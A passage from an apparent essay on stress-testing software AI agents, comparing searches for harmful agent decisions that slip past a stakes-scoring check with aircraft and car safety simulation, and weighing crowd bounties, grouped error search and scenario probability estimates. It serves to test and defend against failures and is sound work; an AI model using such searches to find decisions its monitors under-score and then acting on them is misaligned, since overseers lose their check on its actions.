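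In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid people to find cases that a classifier got wrong, with larger rewards for more confident mistakes. People found more errors than standard testing did, and many of these belonged to coherent groups that the classifier had missed entirely. A developer could offer similar rewards for finding harmful decisions with low stakes scores. People would be good at inventing situations that no simulator includes, but they might overlook failures that seem too strange or dull to try.

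Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the choice of which cases to check. Their method groups a model's confident predictions by features and confidence, then has an oracle label cases from different groups. It samples more from groups that have produced errors while continuing to try others. On both text and images, it found confident errors more efficiently than the alternatives they tested. It works on existing cases, so it needs no simulator. But it relies on errors clustering in the groups. If only one decision in a million in a group is harmful, thousands of labels might miss it, leaving the method with no evidence for sampling that group further.

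These methods could work together. People could suggest new kinds of danger, a stress test could vary each one to find versions with low scores, and a grouped search could look for similar decisions in the agent's records.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

Engineers can simulate an aircraft's movement well because they understand its physics. Even so, Lee and colleagues' simulation left out the early traffic warnings that pilots normally receive, which made some sudden manoeuvres more likely than they are in reality. A software sandbox can reproduce what a command does to files, but customers, attackers and colleagues are much harder to reproduce. The sandbox would also have to run for six simulated weeks to show why changing a backup setting mattered. A case that looks harmful in the sandbox may therefore be harmless in practice, and some real dangers won't appear there.

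Aircraft tests also have an agreed definition of failure, which anyone can check by measuring the distance between two planes. Even for cars, researchers had to replace "any collision" with a more complicated rule about responsibility. People disagree more about what counts as failure for software agents, such as whether sharing an internal document with a contractor is harmful or routine, and distance to failure is also hard to define. The search could count the remaining safeguards, such as backups and required approvals, so that it can make progress before any damage occurs. This would help with database losses but probably not with a misleading email.

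The probability model may be the hardest part to transfer. Lee and colleagues took their two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on radar data from the whole US airspace. Koren and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for the pedestrian, so their "most likely" collision is the most likely one under that assumption. Nobody has a comparable model of everything that a company's employees might ask an agent to do.

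The probability that a language model assigns to a description of a situation is a poor substitute for the probability of the situation itself. If each token has a probability of about 50%, a 100-token description gets about 10³⁰ times the probability of a 200-token one, even if both describe equally common situations. The search would then favour short descriptions over realistic ones.

A more practical approach is to start from the agent's recorded tasks and allow only a few changes whose frequency the developer can estimate, such as a missing backup or a test setting that points to the live database. If 2% of servers have no recent backup, 1% of test settings point to the wrong database, and the two problems are independent, the probability of both is about 0.02%. This estimate could be much too low if the same badly managed servers tend to have both problems, but it is still a reason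 to investigate that situation before one that needs five unlikely changes.
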